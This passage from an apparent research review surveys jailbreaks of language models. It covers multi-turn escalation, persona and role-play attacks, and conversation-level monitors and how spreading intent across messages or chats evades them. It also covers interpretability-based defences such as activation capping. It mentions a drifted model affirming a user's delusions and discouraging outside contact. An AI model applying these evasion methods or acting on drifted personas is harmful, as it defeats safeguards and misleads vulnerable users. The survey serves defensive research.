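Conversation also lets the attacker learn from the target's replies. The two leading attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the previous reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's message-writing component with those of other attacks, its success fell substantially. They suggest that the two leading attacks may do better because they make more use of the target's replies.

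Li and colleagues found something similar with three versions of X-Teaming that had the same limits on turns and retries. Against GPT-4o, success was 54% with a single fixed plan, 64% with a simple method of choosing between plans and 82% when a language model chose each step based on the conversation so far. The rate against Gemini 3.1 Flash rose from 27% to 47%. The more successful versions also had more plans to choose from, so reading the replies may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the results show that attackers with the same limit on turns can have very different success rates.

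### When refusals get firmer

The most recent models in these experiments don't show a steady decline in refusals. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) used a specially trained version of Llama 3.1 70B to attack Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, all leading models in early 2026. The attacker had one conversation with each model for each of five harmful goals, for a total of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds each. Three judges scored every reply from 1, a firm refusal, to 5, a complete answer, and the attacker never saw the scores.

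Four conversations ended in a jailbreak. Three did so in the first round, when the attacker presented the request as legitimate academic or professional work, so there was no earlier refusal to wear down. The fourth did so in the second round, after GPT-5.2 had refused and the attacker had given the request a more respectable purpose. In the conversations without a jailbreak, scores varied at first and then settled at 1 or 2 by rounds six to ten.

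If every message had kept the first round's 20% chance of success, about 10 of the 12 remaining conversations would have ended in a jailbreak by round 10, but only one did. As with persistence, this may be because some requests were always going to fail, because refusals made further refusals more likely, or both.

The study is too small to support general claims. It included only one conversation per goal and model, so it can't show how much results vary by chance. Owiredu-Ashley had planned 6,000 conversations but could not afford them. The attacker was also weak, since it had been trained only on single messages and refused three times to write an attack.

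In earlier trials with up to 30 rounds, the conversation changed the attacker more than the target. After about 15 rounds, the attacker began to copy the target's polite tone, and by rounds 20 to 30 it was thanking the target for its insights and had stopped pursuing its goal. Owiredu-Ashley calls this attacker drift. A better attacker might have found weaknesses that this one missed, so the firm refusals in later rounds partly reflect poor attacks.

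### How a conversation could change the answer

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a long conversation might lead to a harmful answer, and only some of them involve refusals weakening as the conversation goes on. One reason is that safety training may not cover long conversations well. If most of its examples are short exchanges with an obviously harmful request, a model may not have learned to refuse a request that arrives in the eighth message and depends on the previous seven. Wei and colleagues described the same problem, which they called mismatched generalization, for requests written in an unfamiliar code.

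Another explanation is that a model tends to generate text that fits what came before, including its own replies. After several helpful replies on a subject, another one fits better than a refusal. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits the same tendency with invented replies. Foot-in-the-Door is named after a finding in psychology that people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. Persona drift could add to the effect if the conversation also moves the model away from its usual character.

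Consistency can also help the defender, because after several refusals, another refusal fits the conversation best. This would explain why persistence gained so little in Li and colleagues' tests and why refusals became firmer in Owiredu-Ashley's. It also suggests that an attacker does better to avoid a refusal than to argue with one.

The remaining explanation is that the attacker spreads the harmful intent across several messages so that no single message shows it. The bookshop customer who pieces the ending together from small questions gets it without wearing down the assistant's resistance, because each question looks innocent. If the assistant judges each message separately, it may never recognise that it is giving away the ending.

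Work by Sheta and colleagues provides some evidence for this last explanation. They used GradSafe, a detector that checks a model's gradient for a pattern that harmful requests usually produce. The gradient is a calculation of how the model's weights would have to change to make it more likely to agree. They measured the chance that the user messages in a randomly chosen successful Crescendo attack score higher than those in a randomly chosen harmless conversation, where 50% is no better than guessing. When messages were scored one at a time, the result was 50%, so GradSafe did not rate the attacker's messages as more harmful than ordinary ones.

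An attack can succeed without the model's own replies. *M2S* condensed the human-written conversations into single messages, so the model had no chance to reply in between. These messages succeeded between 70.6% and 95.9% of the time, depending on the model, and beat the original conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points.

Attacks like these evidently did not need the model to become gradually more committed. The conversation may have mattered mainly because it let a person find a sequence of requests that worked. However, a condensed message still contains much of the original conversation's content, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of content or order. It also comes from conversations people wrote for 2024 models.

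### Do stronger models give way more?

More capable models are better at following long conversations. If attackers exploit that ability, more capable models should lose more of their resistance as a conversation goes on. Comparisons between models of the same generation and comparisons across generations have produced opposite results.

Zhang and colleagues tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 with the small budget and strict judging. The larger model was easier to attack with four of the five methods. Crescendo succeeded on 63.5% of requests to the 70B model and 45.9% to the 8B model, and X-Teaming succeeded on 59.1% and 39.0%. But GPT-5 was much harder to attack than the less capable GPT-4o with all five methods. OpenAI had also done more safety work by the time it released GPT-5, and the researchers note that results for models like GPT-5 may include the effect of external safeguards.

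These comparisons show which model is easier to attack in conversation, but not how much the conversation contributed. A model whose attack success rate rises from 5% to 40% has lost far more resistance than one whose rate rises from 35% to 45%, although the first model's final rate is lower. Researchers therefore need to know how each model responds to the same requests without a conversation.

Li and colleagues tested four models, but whether escalation had a larger effect on Llama 3 or the newer Llama 3.3 70B depends on how one measures the change. Replacing a direct request with an escalating conversation raised the success rate by 62 percentage points for Llama 3 and by 39 for Llama 3.3 70B. But the relative increase was larger for the newer model, with the rate rising almost ninefold, while it nearly tripled for Llama 3. Four models with different training are also too few to reveal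 a trend.

Data from real conversations are more encouraging about newer models, though they don't isolate the effect of capability either. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that harmful replies fell significantly as developers released models that were better at preventing jailbreaks, while users' attempts stayed about the same. Users' jailbreaks were not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations. These findings cover conversations in general, where long, carefully planned attacks may be rare.

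Researchers still need a test that sends direct requests, repeated requests and escalating conversations to several sizes of one model family with the same safety training. It would have to include recent models, because all four models in the comparison of persistence and escalation date from 2024. Without this test, there is little basis for claiming that the effect of conversation grows or shrinks with capability.

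### Monitoring whole conversations

If no single message reveals what the attacker wants, a developer can monitor the conversation as a whole. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a defence that does this without retraining the model. It gives each new message a risk score, R, from 1 to 5. Two further checks look for signs of harmful intent in the history and for earlier replies that might have helped with something harmful. In simplified form, the defence combines them like this:

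total risk = R + (1 − (R − 1) ÷ 4) × H

R is the risk score of the new message, from 1 if it looks harmless to 5 if it is obviously dangerous. H is the risk from the history and replies, and is 0 if neither check raises an alarm. All of H is added to the total when R is 1, and none of it when R is 5. If both checks have raised an alarm and H is 2, a harmless-looking message has a total risk of 3 instead of 1, while an obviously dangerous one stays at 5. The defence adds a penalty if the total keeps rising. Depending on the result, it answers normally, answers with extra caution or refuses.

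Ma and colleagues tested the defence on two small open models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. Two strong multi-turn attacks succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time without any defence, and between 0.2% and 4.0% of the time with this one. Two older defences that checked each message separately worked well against one of the attacks, but the other still succeeded on up to 86% of requests. The new defence could identify more than 70% of the attacks only from the second message onwards, so checking just the opening message would have missed most attacks.

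The harm to ordinary users is harder to judge, because the test of harmless requests used only single prompts. Refusals on that test rose by 2.8 percentage points for each model. A long, innocent conversation gives a monitor many more chances to raise a false alarm. If each message had an independent 1% chance of causing one, about 26% of 30-message conversations would contain at least one. False alarms are especially disruptive with this design because, after one refusal, it refuses everything else in the conversation.

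Tests by Sheta and colleagues show how serious false alarms can be. They tested how well the detector that looks for a pattern in the model's gradient could tell the 537 human-written attacks from harmless conversations. With artificial harmless conversations, it ranked an attack above a harmless conversation 98% of the time. With 2,000 real conversations of similar length, that fell to 76%. The alarm threshold that had worked for the artificial conversations flagged more than 90% of the real ones.

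More context did not necessarily help the detector either. On Llama 3.1 8B, it worked best when it scored each message separately and took the highest score. Scoring longer stretches of conversation worked less well, probably because the harmless messages diluted the signal from the harmful ones. On Qwen2.5 7B, scoring the whole history worked best, but even then the detector did barely better than guessing. A developer can't assume that settings chosen for one model will suit another.

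An attacker can also spread a task over several separate chats and combine the answers. Each part would look harmless to a monitor that reads one chat at a time. Li and colleagues argue that developers would need to link related conversations to detect such attacks. They found few studies of these attacks and none with code suitable for a controlled test, so it is unclear how well linking would work or how many innocent users it would affect.

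### Disrupting the attacker's feedback

Automated attackers usually use a judge to score each reply and guide the next message. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that misleads this judge. A small language model rewords every reply before the user sees it, keeping the meaning but making it score as more harmful. The scores then show progress where there is none, and the attacker pursues approaches that don't work.

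They tested the defence on GPT-4o with the same five attacks that Zhang and colleagues used. They judged success on the model's original replies, so the rewording could not affect the score directly. The attacks' average success rate fell from 58.3% to 8.6%. The best filter that checked messages separately reduced it only to 40.4%, and two detectors that took account of the conversation's history reduced it to 50.2% and 54.2%. Evidently, a monitor has to be able to recognise an attack as well as have access to the whole conversation.

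This result also helps explain why multi-turn attacks work. The defence left GPT-4o's safety training unchanged and still allowed a conversation, but most of the attacks failed once their feedback became misleading. Much of their success must therefore have depended on accurate feedback from the replies. Success rates fell partly because attacks stopped early after a failed attempt was mistaken for a success. X-Teaming's success rate was 73.0% without the defence and 17.0% with it, but rose to 30.8% when Gong and colleagues prevented it from stopping early.

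They also did the opposite, making replies look less harmful than they were. X-Teaming then revised its messages more often, an average of 10.44 times, up from 7.56, and held slightly longer conversations, but it still succeeded only 34.8% of the time. The extra tries helped little because X-Teaming couldn't identify which ones had brought it closer to success.

The defence worked less well when the attacker used a stronger judge. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, X-Teaming's success rate fell from 65.2% to 34.8%, whereas with GPT-4o it fell from 51.6% to 6.4%. Rewording every reply also adds cost and delay. In tests, GPT-4 followed precise instructions almost as well as before, but its average score on a general conversation test fell from 8.99 to 8.34 out of 10. An automated judge graded that test, so the rewording may have misled that judge as well.

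A human attacker may be harder to mislead, because the rewording keeps the meaning and a person can read the reply without a judge. Gong and colleagues say that their defence is also unlikely to remain effective against an attack prepared on a different model, since the attacker then needs no feedback from the protected model.

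## How role-play and personas weaken refusals

A user who wants help that a model would refuse can ask the model to answer as somebody else. The harmful request often stays in plain view, without any code or gradual build-up, and one message may be enough. (Real attackers have also claimed false identities for themselves, but in role-play the model is the one that takes on a character.)

There are two main explanations for why role-play weakens refusals. Refusing may be a habit of the model's default character that other characters lack. Or the character may matter less than the instructions that usually come with it, which set a scene and tell the model what to write. Both may be true, but they suggest different defences. If the first is right, developers should keep the model close to its default character. If the second is right, they should make sure the model still refuses harmful requests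 whatever instructions surround them.

### Many characters and one default

Pretraining text includes plays, interviews, forum arguments and confessions. To predict the next line of a play, a model has to keep track of who is speaking, so it learns how different kinds of people talk. A base model has no fixed character and can continue a text as a doctor, a pirate or a con artist. Later training makes the Assistant persona the default.

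The model can still play the other characters, and developers want to keep them because novelists, game designers and language teachers use them. But the bookshop's assistant learned to keep endings secret while speaking as a polite bookseller. In most text where a retired detective looks back on an old case, he names the murderer, so when the assistant speaks as the detective, the most likely continuation gives the ending away.

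The default character may also be poorly defined. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a 2025 argument by a writer known as Nostalgebraist that developers asked models to play a fictional character, the assistant, that nobody had fully defined. On this view, the models filled the gaps with patterns from pretraining and from inconsistent examples of how assistants behave.

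Studies of models' internal activity suggest that models may use some of the same mechanisms to switch from the Assistant to a role-play persona as they do to switch from answering as the Assistant to writing a story. *Many Are My Names* (2026) identified features, which are recognisable patterns in a model's activity, and found that strengthening or weakening some of them moved the model between its Assistant and role-play personas.

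### Persona attacks written by a model

Role-play scripts were already popular online when Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) made persona attacks systematic in *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*. They used GPT-4 to generate prompts that gave a model a character likely to comply with a particular kind of harmful request. Personas raised GPT-4's rate of harmful answers from 0.23% to 42.48%.

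The researchers then tried the same prompts on Claude 2 and on Vicuna 33B, a less capable open model. Claude 2 was the most vulnerable of the three. This was surprising because other researchers' best attacks of a different kind had worked 46.9% of the time on GPT-4 and only 2.1% of the time on Claude 2.

Persona attacks still worked on much newer open models. *The Assistant Axis* tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B on 1,100 combinations of persona and harmful question, covering 44 kinds of harm, from Shah and colleagues' dataset. Across the three models, the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.5% to 4.5% when the questions were asked directly, and from 65.3% to 88.5% when the persona came first. A language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

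These rates show how well persona attacks can work. But a prompt that creates an extremist character may also describe that character's beliefs and give reasons to act on them, so the researchers looked inside the models to find out whether the change of character itself matters.

### Finding the Assistant inside a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Similar text tends to produce similar activations, so researchers can look for a pattern that corresponds to a character.

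The researchers began with 275 roles, from reviewers and lawyers to ghosts and whales. They asked each model to answer 240 questions in each role, under five different sets of instructions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. Another model judged whether each reply was in character. The researchers then averaged the activations from the in-character replies to get a typical pattern for each role.

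They then looked for the largest differences between these patterns. In all three models, the main difference lay along a line from fantastical or theatrical characters, such as the bard and the ghost, to roles like evaluator and consultant. The roles fell in very similar positions along this line in each pair of models, with correlations above 0.92. The models' ordinary replies were close to the consultant end, which suggested that the line measured how much a reply resembled the Assistant.

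To measure this more directly, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis by subtraction:

Assistant Axis = average activations as the Assistant − average activations across the other roles

A reply's position on the axis shows how far its activations point in that direction. If h is the list of activations and v is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, the position is:

⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d

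Here d is the number of entries in each list. A high result means the activations resemble those of the default Assistant, and a low result means they resemble those of a model playing another role.

To test whether the pattern causes the behaviour or only accompanies it, the researchers changed the activations while the models were writing. Pushing the activations away from the Assistant end made models more likely to adopt a role completely. When asked to act as an economist, Qwen normally still described itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after the push it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing towards the Assistant end significantly reduced harmful answers to persona attacks. The models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer, such as suggesting a boycott where an extremist character had suggested sabotage.

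The axis seems to originate in pretraining. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the Assistant end, the models' self-descriptions increasingly resembled those of therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals. Later training evidently built the Assistant partly from human characters that the models had already learned.

### Does distance from the Assistant lead to harm?

In a two-turn test, the researchers separated the change of character from the harmful request. They first gave the model a role and an unrelated harmless question, then asked a harmful question without mentioning the role again. They paired each of 2,750 different first turns with 440 harmful questions.

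Models that were further from the Assistant after the first turn gave more harmful answers in the second. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Replies near the Assistant end very rarely led to a harmful answer.

That leaves most of the variation unexplained, and the choice of character accounts for some of it. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the default character seems to make harmful answers possible but not certain. A model can therefore play a pirate and still refuse to help with a real robbery.

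Ordinary working roles can affect refusals too. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested shared prompts that set up a model for everyday tasks. A philosophy tutor prompt raised jailbreak success by 50 percentage points, even though a tutor seems close to a helpful assistant, while a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10. The study found no simple feature of the prompts that explained the differences, so a developer can't judge a role's safety from its name alone.

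### Which conversations cause drift

Persona drift can happen even when no one asks the model to play a part. To see when it happens, the researchers had three leading models act as users and talk to the test models for up to 15 turns. The conversations covered coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI.

The test models stayed close to the default Assistant persona in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted furthest from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept them close to it. Emotional disclosures moved them away, as did demands to describe their inner experience or write in a particular author's voice.

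Such drift can hurt people who have no harmful intent. In one simulated conversation, Qwen told a user with growing delusions about AI that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, it promised an isolated user that it would always be there, and did not encourage them to talk to anyone else. These conversations are case studies the researchers selected, so they don't show how often real users encounter such drift.

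The average position on the axis fell over the course of the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, which looks like the gradual wearing down that some researchers suspect in long jailbreaks. To test whether drift builds up from turn to turn, the researchers tried to predict a model's position from the user's latest message alone. That message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

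Suppose the Assistant's usual position is 10, and a user sends the same emotional message to two models, one at 9 and the other at 5. If the message shifted each model by a set amount, both might move down by three, to 6 and 2, and the message would predict the size of the movement. If the message instead largely determined where each model ended up, both might land near 4, having moved by about five and one. The message would then predict the position well and the movement poorly, as the researchers found.

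The result counts against the simple explanation that small pushes add up until the model gives way. A steady decline could instead happen because the user's messages become more emotional as the conversation goes on. But the result doesn't make earlier messages irrelevant, because users choose each message in response to what came before, and a late message may contain clues about the earlier conversation.

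A role-play jailbreak of Qwen fits this account. The first message cast the model as an information broker who helped with insider trading, and its position on the axis dropped. Questions about the broker's background pushed it lower still, but requests for ordinary explanations brought it back up. After enough of these ordinary requests, the model refused the next harmful one in half of the researchers' repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

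Coding may be less protective over much longer sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 leading models from 10 organisations in sessions where a model works through a programming task over many steps. Some drifted almost immediately, some after tens of steps, and one hardly changed over as many as 1,500 steps. Neither the model's family nor whether it was a reasoning model predicted how far it drifted. Replacing the earlier part of a session with a summary, which developers do to save space, did not reliably reset the model.

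The two studies measured drift differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. *The Assistant Axis* used activations over 15 turns, whereas *ContextEcho* looked at behaviour and mostly found changes in how models spoke and described themselves. A model that has picked up a programmer's slang may still refuse to write malware, so this drift doesn't show that refusals have failed, though it is a reason to test them in long sessions.

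### Holding a model near its default

If distance from the Assistant lets harmful characters in, a developer could limit the distance. The researchers behind *The Assistant Axis* tested a method called activation capping, which changes a model's activations only when they fall too far from the Assistant end:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

The arrow means that the expression on the right replaces the activations h. As before, v is the axis and ⟨h, v⟩ is the position on it. The threshold τ (tau) is the lowest position the developer allows, and "min" means the smaller of two numbers.

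Suppose τ is 5. If the position is 7, the smaller of 7 − 5 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. If the position is 3, the smaller of 3 − 5 and 0 is −2. Subtracting −2 times v adds 2 in the Assistant direction, which brings the position back up to 5. The rest of the activations, including the parts that represent the conversation's topic, stay the same.

Capping worked only when applied to several layers, 8 of the 64 in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama. With the threshold near the Assistant's typical position, it cut harmful answers to persona attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The capped models could still play characters. Qwen, for example, accepted the role of the information broker but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

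Even so, if a model answers harmfully 65% to 88% of the time, a 60% cut still leaves a rate of 26% to 35%. The researchers also chose the best settings using the same tests they reported results on, so the method might do slightly worse on new attacks. As with other safeguards, anyone running an open model could leave the method out.

Capping does not undo everything that accompanies a move along the axis. *Social Priors* (2026), from another group, trained four versions of Qwen3 32B to hold different beliefs about their social world, and all four moved away from the Assistant end. When the researchers applied the published axis and capping settings, the models endorsed the trained beliefs as strongly as before, so the movement was not what sustained those beliefs.

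The original three models are also a narrow sample, since none was a reasoning model or among the most capable at the time. In the drift experiments, other AI models played the users. In more advanced models, the Assistant persona may not correspond to a single linear direction, and part of it may be stored in the weights in a way that activations don't reveal.

### The character or the instructions around it?

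The results on the axis support the idea that refusing belongs mainly to the default character. But the prompts that moved models along the axis often contained a scene and instructions as well as a character. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) separated such prompts into their parts.

They wrote four role-play "wrappers", texts that surround a harmful request without changing its wording. Each had three removable segments: a persona with its assignment, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. Including or omitting each segment gives eight combinations, from the plain request to the complete wrapper. The researchers tested all eight on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B.

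With the complete wrappers, refusal rates fell from between 41.0% and 99.4% for plain requests to between 0% and 10.4% for wrapped ones, depending on the model and the test set. Most of the models were also missing their standing instruction to be a helpful assistant when the wrapper was present, which might account for some of the drop. The experiment with eight combinations avoided this problem by treating standing instructions the same way throughout.

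The table shows how much adding each segment to other segments raised the rate of harmful answers, averaged over all models, wrappers and test sets.

| Segment added | Segments already present | Rise in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Closing instructions | Scenario | 53.7 points |
| Scenario | Closing instructions | 38.4 points |
| Persona | Scenario and closing instructions | 12.4 points |

The persona added less than the scenario or the instructions, even though this kind of attack is named after it. On average, the scenario and the instructions each worked better with the other present. A scenario may make a harmful answer seem appropriate even if it contains no request for one, while instructions about the answer leave less room for a refusal. This fits Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives, in which following the user's harmless-looking instructions works against staying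 safe.

This comparison may understate how much characters matter. The researchers added the persona last, when the other two segments had already produced many harmful answers and left less room for a further rise. A scenario can also imply a character without naming one. If a prompt describes a planning meeting and asks for the minutes, the model has to write as someone who was there. All four wrappers imitated professional or scholarly work, so a study of openly villainous characters might find that the persona contributes more.

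### Where the refusal gets lost

Chowdhury and colleagues also asked whether role-play stops a model from detecting harm or from acting on what it detects. They paired every harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form. To measure how strongly a model detected harm, they took the difference between its average activations for the two groups, which they call the harmful–benign contrast.

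They measured the contrast in two places, over the words of the request and over the markers just before the model starts its answer. For each place, they compared the contrast under role-play with the contrast for plain requests:

score = ⟨role-play contrast, plain contrast⟩ ÷ ⟨plain contrast, plain contrast⟩

As before, the angle brackets mean multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. A score near 1 means the signal is about as strong as without role-play, and a score near 0 means little of it is left. For example, if the plain contrast is (4, 0) and the role-play contrast is (3, 2), the score is 12 ÷ 16 = 0.75.

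The researchers call the score at the request "harmfulness retention" and the score just before the answer "refusal transfer". They could compare successful and unsuccessful role-play in three of the models, on one of the two test sets. When role-play overturned a refusal, harmfulness retention in the later layers was between 0.75 and 0.80, while refusal transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. The models still registered most of the harm while reading the request, but the signal was very weak by the time they began to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between registering harm and refusing the "safety relay", and they call this weakening "safety-relay attenuation".

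When a model kept refusing despite the role-play, refusal transfer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. That is still far below 1, so role-play weakened the signal even when it failed as an attack. The two places also contain different words and follow different amounts of text, so the pair of scores can't prove that a single signal carries over from one to the other.

The researchers got better evidence by changing the activations directly. Without changing the prompt, they restored what role-play had removed from the contrast just before the answer. With the best settings, the models refused every request that role-play had got them to answer. However, the researchers had worked out the change using those same requests, so they treat this result as exploratory.

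In a stricter test, the researchers worked out changes to the models' activations on one set of requests and applied them to another. When a prompt had closing instructions and a scenario but no persona, reversing the scenario's effect cut harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points across the four models. Reversing the persona's effect in complete wrappers helped much less. It cut harmful answers by 16 points on Gemma and made little difference on the other models. The scenario seemed to matter more than the named character, both in the prompt text and in the models' activations.

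Reversing the scenario's effect is too crude to use as a defence, because it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points on Llama and 87.4 points on Gemma. A bookshop assistant protected this way would keep the endings secret, but it might also refuse to recommend a novel.

### When a stronger refusal signal is not enough

If role-play only weakened the refusal signal, strengthening that signal should restore refusals. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, tried this on models with different designs. Most chat models are transformers, which look back over all the earlier text as they write, but Falcon-Mamba 7B is a state-space model, which carries forward a running summary of that text.

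The researchers found a refusal direction in each model by subtracting its average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. A detector checked each prompt, and if it judged a prompt harmful, the software pushed the model's activations along the refusal direction for the whole reply. The table shows how often three kinds of jailbreak succeeded on Falcon-Mamba.

| Attack | No defence | Refusal strengthened |
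|---|---|---|
| Forced agreeable opening | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |

Role-play was the hardest jailbreak to stop. With the defence on, 169 of the 200 role-play replies opened with a disclaimer typical of a refusal, up from 13 with it off. But in some of these replies, the model then returned to character and answered anyway. Bosco and Srinivasan think this happens because the persona is still in the prompt and influences each new word the model writes. On Mistral 7B, a transformer, strengthening refusal raised the success rate of role-play from 63.5% to 78.0%.

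They then looked for a separate persona direction, the change in activations that the role-play text itself causes. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In Falcon-Mamba, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.30, so the two were slightly opposed but mostly unrelated.

In a simpler version of the defence that acted on one layer, strengthening refusal cut the success rate of role-play jailbreaks from 81.5% to 38.0%. Suppressing the persona direction alone cut it only to 79.5%, and doing both cut it to 17.5%. Suppressing the persona did little by itself to make the model refuse, while strengthening refusal alone left a persona that the model could return to.

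This combined approach did not work reliably across models and attacks. On Mistral, it cut the success rate of one persona attack from 97.0% to 5.0%, but the rate for the ordinary role-play attack fell only from 86.0% to 51.0%. It also failed in different ways on two models with other designs. Developers would need to tune it separately for each model, and perhaps for each style of role-play.

On another test, Bosco and Srinivasan found that a simpler method, sending a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fired, worked as well as adjusting the activations. Because the reply is fixed, it can't slip back into character. But this method depends entirely on the detector, and a well-known role-play script made the detector miss every harmful request on one of the models.

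### Are better role-players easier to turn?

Comparisons between models don't clearly show that more capable models are more vulnerable to persona attacks. Such a link would follow if role-play skill improves with general capability and if models that stay in character more convincingly are harder to bring back to their usual refusals. The popular scripts that Wei and colleagues tested worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on the more capable GPT-4, while Shah and colleagues' prompts worked better on Claude 2 than on the less capable Vicuna.

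In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (2025), persona prompts cut refusals to about 1–3% on both GPT-4o mini and the more capable GPT-4o. Refusals were so close to zero on both models that the attack could hardly have revealed a difference between them. Adding a standing warning against adopting a bad persona restored more refusals on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini, which suggests that capability may help a model follow both safety instructions and assigned roles.

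More recent models are much harder to attack in general, though results still vary between versions. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that one-shot persuasion, a related but different kind of attack, worked on 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Claude Fable 5.1, so Fable 5.1 was easier to persuade than its predecessor. These figures don't measure how well role-play attacks would work or how well each model plays a role.

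Role-play skill does not simply follow general ability either. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models on 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judging model deducted points for acting out of character. Average scores fell at each level, from 3.21 for heroes to 2.62 for villains, with the biggest drop between flawed but well-meaning characters and selfish ones. Models often replaced a villain's cunning with shouting and threats.

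GLM-4.6, which ranked tenth on a public leaderboard of chat models, was the best at playing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked second on that leaderboard but sixteenth of 18 at playing villains. Across the 18 entries, the correlation between the two sets of published scores is close to zero. Yi and colleagues think that safety training makes models worse at playing characters who lie and manipulate, and they note that models known for strong safety training did particularly badly.

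If they are right, good acting and weak refusals could be linked even if neither caused the other, because light safety training might leave a model both better at playing villains and easier to jailbreak. Yi and colleagues also measured the quality of the acting, not whether it gave anyone harmful help, and a model can play a convincing poisoner without providing a working recipe.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest to directly testing whether making models better at role-play weakens their refusals, in *Beware of Your Po!*. They trained 95 copies of Llama 3 8B, each to play a different character. The average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, while the share of harmful requests the models refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%.

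How much role-play training weakened refusals depended heavily on the character. The copy trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in a series of horror films, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, while the one trained as the physicist Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%.

Zhao and colleagues then tried a safer training method. It picks out the examples that a model told to be unsafe would favour more strongly than a model told to play the character. Training then keeps the model close to its original behaviour on those examples. The table compares the method's results with those of ordinary role-play training, averaged over ten characters.

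| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play score before training | 21.5 | 18.8 | 19.9 |
| After ordinary training | 26.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 |
| After safer training | 26.9 | 26.3 | 28.7 |
| Harmful requests refused before training | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| After ordinary training | 73% | 81% | 91% |
| After safer training | 87% | 92% | 95% |

With the safer method, all three models improved about as much at role-play as with ordinary training but kept more of their refusals. Even with ordinary training, getting better at role-play evidently didn't require a set loss of safety. Gemma gained the most in role-play and lost the fewest refusals, while Llama gained the least and lost the most.

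The role-play score is limited because it mainly measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference answer. A model could raise it by copying a character's catchphrases, without any deeper skill. Earlier research also found that further training on entirely harmless material can weaken refusals, so some of the loss may be unrelated to role-play.

*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) found similar variation in models trained on medical questions. Adding role-play to the training examples made Llama 3 less safe but in some cases made Mistral and Qwen2 safer. Adding sentences that reminded a model that it was a language model usually preserved its refusals, and role-play in the same examples then made little difference. This fits the idea that refusals depend partly on which character the model is playing.

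None of these studies separates the effects of role-play skill and safety training in models of different capability. A proper test would give several sizes of one model the same safety training, then improve role-play in some copies but not others. Researchers could see whether the copies with better role-play were easier to jailbreak, and whether the difference grew with size. Zhao and colleagues' methods would be a reasonable starting point, but their largest model had only 9 billion parameters.

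## How much a successful jailbreak of a stronger model yields

An attacker who gets past a refusal still needs a correct answer, and the model may get it wrong. The bookshop's assistant, for example, may name the wrong murderer. A stronger model should make fewer such mistakes, so attackers could be better off even if its developer made jailbreaks rarer, as with Models A and B in the earlier invented example. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much a jailbreak worsens a model's answers and what an attacker can do with them.

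### Measuring the jailbreak tax

The idea of a jailbreak tax came partly from a failed attempt to reproduce a result. Other researchers had reported a 43% success rate on GPT-4 from translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the answers were mostly empty or incoherent. They suspected that jailbreaks make models more willing to answer but less able to.

"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested whether jailbreaks affect a model's ability to answer well, separately from its willingness to answer. The first experiment tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training. Dolphin answers harmful requests anyway, so a jailbreak could change only the quality of its answers. The second experiment applied the same jailbreaks to harmless general-knowledge questions, which GPT-4o had no reason to refuse. In both experiments,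 the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this loss its name and measured it using questions with known answers. It is hard to check whether instructions for a bomb would work, so they made models refuse harmless questions about biology and maths, and then jailbroke them. They calculated the tax like this:

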